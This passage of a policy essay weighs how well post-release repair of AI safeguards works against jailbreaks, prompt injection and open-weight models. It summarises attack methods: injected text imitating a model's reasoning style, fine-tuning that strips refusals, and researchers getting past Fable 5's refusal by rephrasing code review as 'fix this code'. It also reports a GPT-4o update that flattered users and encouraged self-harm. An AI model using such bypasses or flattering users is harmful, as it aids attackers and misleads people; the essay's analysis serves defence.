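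*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial answer. Its hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice attacker might pay. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 available, so the developer could easily outbid one. But the developer can buy only the jailbreaks that are for sale, and a seller can still sell the same jailbreak to someone else.

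### Whether a repair stops the whole class

Critics compare repairing AI systems to whack-a-mole because new problems appear as old ones are fixed. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give a technical reason for this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which Willison discussed in June 2026. A chatbot's software marks text as coming from the user, the developer or the model's own reasoning. The researchers found that models rely more on a passage's style than on these marks, so an attacker can write text that resembles the model's reasoning, and the model may treat it as its own. When the researchers reworded such attacks to remove the expected style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

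Ye and colleagues expect developers to keep fixing attacks one at a time unless models learn to recognise who is speaking. A classifier trained on one imitation of the model's reasoning might miss another, because there is no clear boundary between styles. But the result also suggests a broader repair, in which a system could reword all outside text before the model reads it. Attackers would then have to find text that still works after rewording, which is harder.

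Developers can reply that each round of fixes makes their systems harder to attack. AISI's tests give this some support, because the time its testers needed rose sharply for some models, but they still found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing.

Benchmark results for retrained classifiers suggest that a good repair stops most, but not all, attacks of a known type. Whether that is enough depends on how often the attacker has to succeed. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 operating a computer, safeguards prevented 89% of prompt injections. Willison called the result really bad and said that even 99% would be a failing grade in application security. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of success, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Newer models do better, but repeated attempts still raise the attacker's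 chance of success. An attacker who needs only one success can use any variant the repair missed, while one who needs hundreds of good answers will have much more trouble.

### Three harms and the time they take

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could use a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, to argue that its repairs will arrive in time. The developer sets a limit on expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year, and does not release a model whose estimated risk exceeds it. After release, a paid red team keeps attacking the safeguards. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards within a month or restricts access.

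One model of misuse risk multiplies the number of people who attempt the harm each year, the damage from a success, and the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Safeguards lower this chance by slowing attackers down. Suppose a project needs answers to 60 harmful requests and the attacker can use three answers a day. Without safeguards, he has all the answers after 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 100 days, he needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then.

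Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. Risk rose gradually because people still had to carry out their projects. It passed the limit after three months, so a one-month repair would have been fast enough. But they chose the month arbitrarily and call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume an attempt takes at least two weeks of work and leave faster harms as an open problem.

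The argument for repair after release assumes that attackers need repeated help from a model. This assumption fits biological weapons best. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it expected, on the advice of biosecurity experts, that attackers would need repeated help, but it said it was still unsure how long they would need access. If models become good enough to give a reliable plan in a few conversations, the argument for repair becomes much weaker.

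A cyberattack may need only one session, and an agent that reads a hidden instruction may do damage in seconds. To compare the three cases, suppose one new attacker starts using a jailbreak or injection each day. If causing the harm takes *H* days of access and the patch arrives after *T* days, then *T* − *H* attackers finish before the patch, or none if *H* is longer than *T*. The access times below are illustrative.

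| Harm | Access needed | Attacks completed before a patch on day 14 | Attacks completed before a patch on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons project that depends on the model | 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| Break-in carried out by an AI agent | 5 hours | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| Hijacked agent that sends out private files | Seconds | 14 | 1 |

Faster repair prevents most of the break-ins and hijackings, but not the first ones. Peng and colleagues write in *Rapid Response* that relying only on rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful output can directly cause substantial harm, and that the approach suits cases where each failure does little damage.

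Developers can reply that repair is only one of their layers of protection against cyberattacks. Anthropic also relies on Fable 5's wide safety margin and on looking for patterns of misuse afterwards. This is a good reply, but it means that the safeguards in place on release day have to stop the worst attacks. A developer that expects its first universal cyber jailbreak to appear within a week should ask what an attacker could do with the model in that week, which a quick repair process does not address.

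The loss from one hijacked agent is usually limited to what that agent can reach, so repair is a reasonable way to protect later victims, as it is with ordinary fraud. But it is a poor way to protect a company whose agent can transfer all its money. Narrower permissions work better there. Amer and colleagues support this with a proof that a monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions.

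### Copies that a patch cannot reach

The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI can stop offering that model, but it cannot withdraw or change the copies people already have.

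Open weights undermine most of the argument for repair. The developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, and users can switch off any separate classifier. They can also remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples), after which they do not need a jailbreak. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fewer than 100 examples can defeat even techniques designed to prevent this removal. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

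*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, and restricting open models would not prevent it. That is correct, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, delete the altered model or close the service. Open release has benefits, such as letting independent researchers study a powerful model closely, but the developer gives up those means of repair.

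Protection for open-weight models therefore has to be built in before release. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One method they describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where dangerous and useful knowledge are nearly the same.

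A developer can also offer a model through its own service for a while and release the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Testing should include how a malicious user could change the model by fine-tuning it, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that such tests are uncommon. It adds that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for a different safety margin for open-weight models because most protections that work after deployment are unavailable for them.

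Open-weight models also limit what repairing closed models can achieve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that they trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that gap continues, an ability that a developer restricts through repairs today may be available without any safeguards within a year. The repairs would still give people time to prepare vaccines or fix vulnerable software.

Older hosted models present a smaller version of the problem. A classifier that protects the newest model does not automatically protect them, and each may respond differently to the same attack. They can reasonably have lighter safeguards if they are much less capable, as Anthropic judged when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protection than Sonnet 4. But a developer should check each reported jailbreak against every version it still offers, including those sold through other companies' platforms. A developer also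 cannot patch a stolen copy, which is why Anthropic's 2025 protections included measures against model theft.

### How much to require before release

Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible". It aims to find the major jailbreaks before attackers do, and uses several layers of safeguards so that each jailbreak takes a lot of effort. This is a sensible way to run a hosted model, but the public cannot tell from it how weak the safeguards would have to be for the company to hold a model back.

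People who want a minimum standard before release are asking for that number. FAR.AI's standard covers attacks that are already known or easy to find, and Clymer and colleagues propose a threshold for estimated harm. The impossibility proofs don't rule out either, because a standard need not demand perfection. Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers replace rules such as "never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. A regulator could require, for example, that a named group of testers spend 300 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule used earlier for bounties, this would show with 95% confidence that such testers find fewer than one per 100 hours. That is a low bar for a model that can break into networks, but outsiders could check whether a model meets it.

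A strict standard can also push developers to block too much. Katie Moussouris makes the strongest case against this in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote after reading the Amazon paper. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, she agreed that the technique was easy but thought its value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers.

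After Anthropic released its new classifier, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the fix was slowing defenders down, as she had predicted. She compared this to the 1990s, when American export controls on strong encryption led companies to ship weak encryption, making it easy for criminals to steal data. Many of her colleagues shared her view of the export controls. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that 76 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift them, and it judged that the restrictions probably hurt defenders more than attackers.

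Moussouris's argument is convincing for the Amazon technique, because attackers could get the same results from other models. It would be weaker for a jailbreak that gave them something they could not get elsewhere, and weaker still for biology, where blocking a detailed protocol hinders defenders much less. She wants defenders to have broad access as quickly as possible, and points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Broad access depends on the better access controls that Anthropic wants before it unblocks professional testing.
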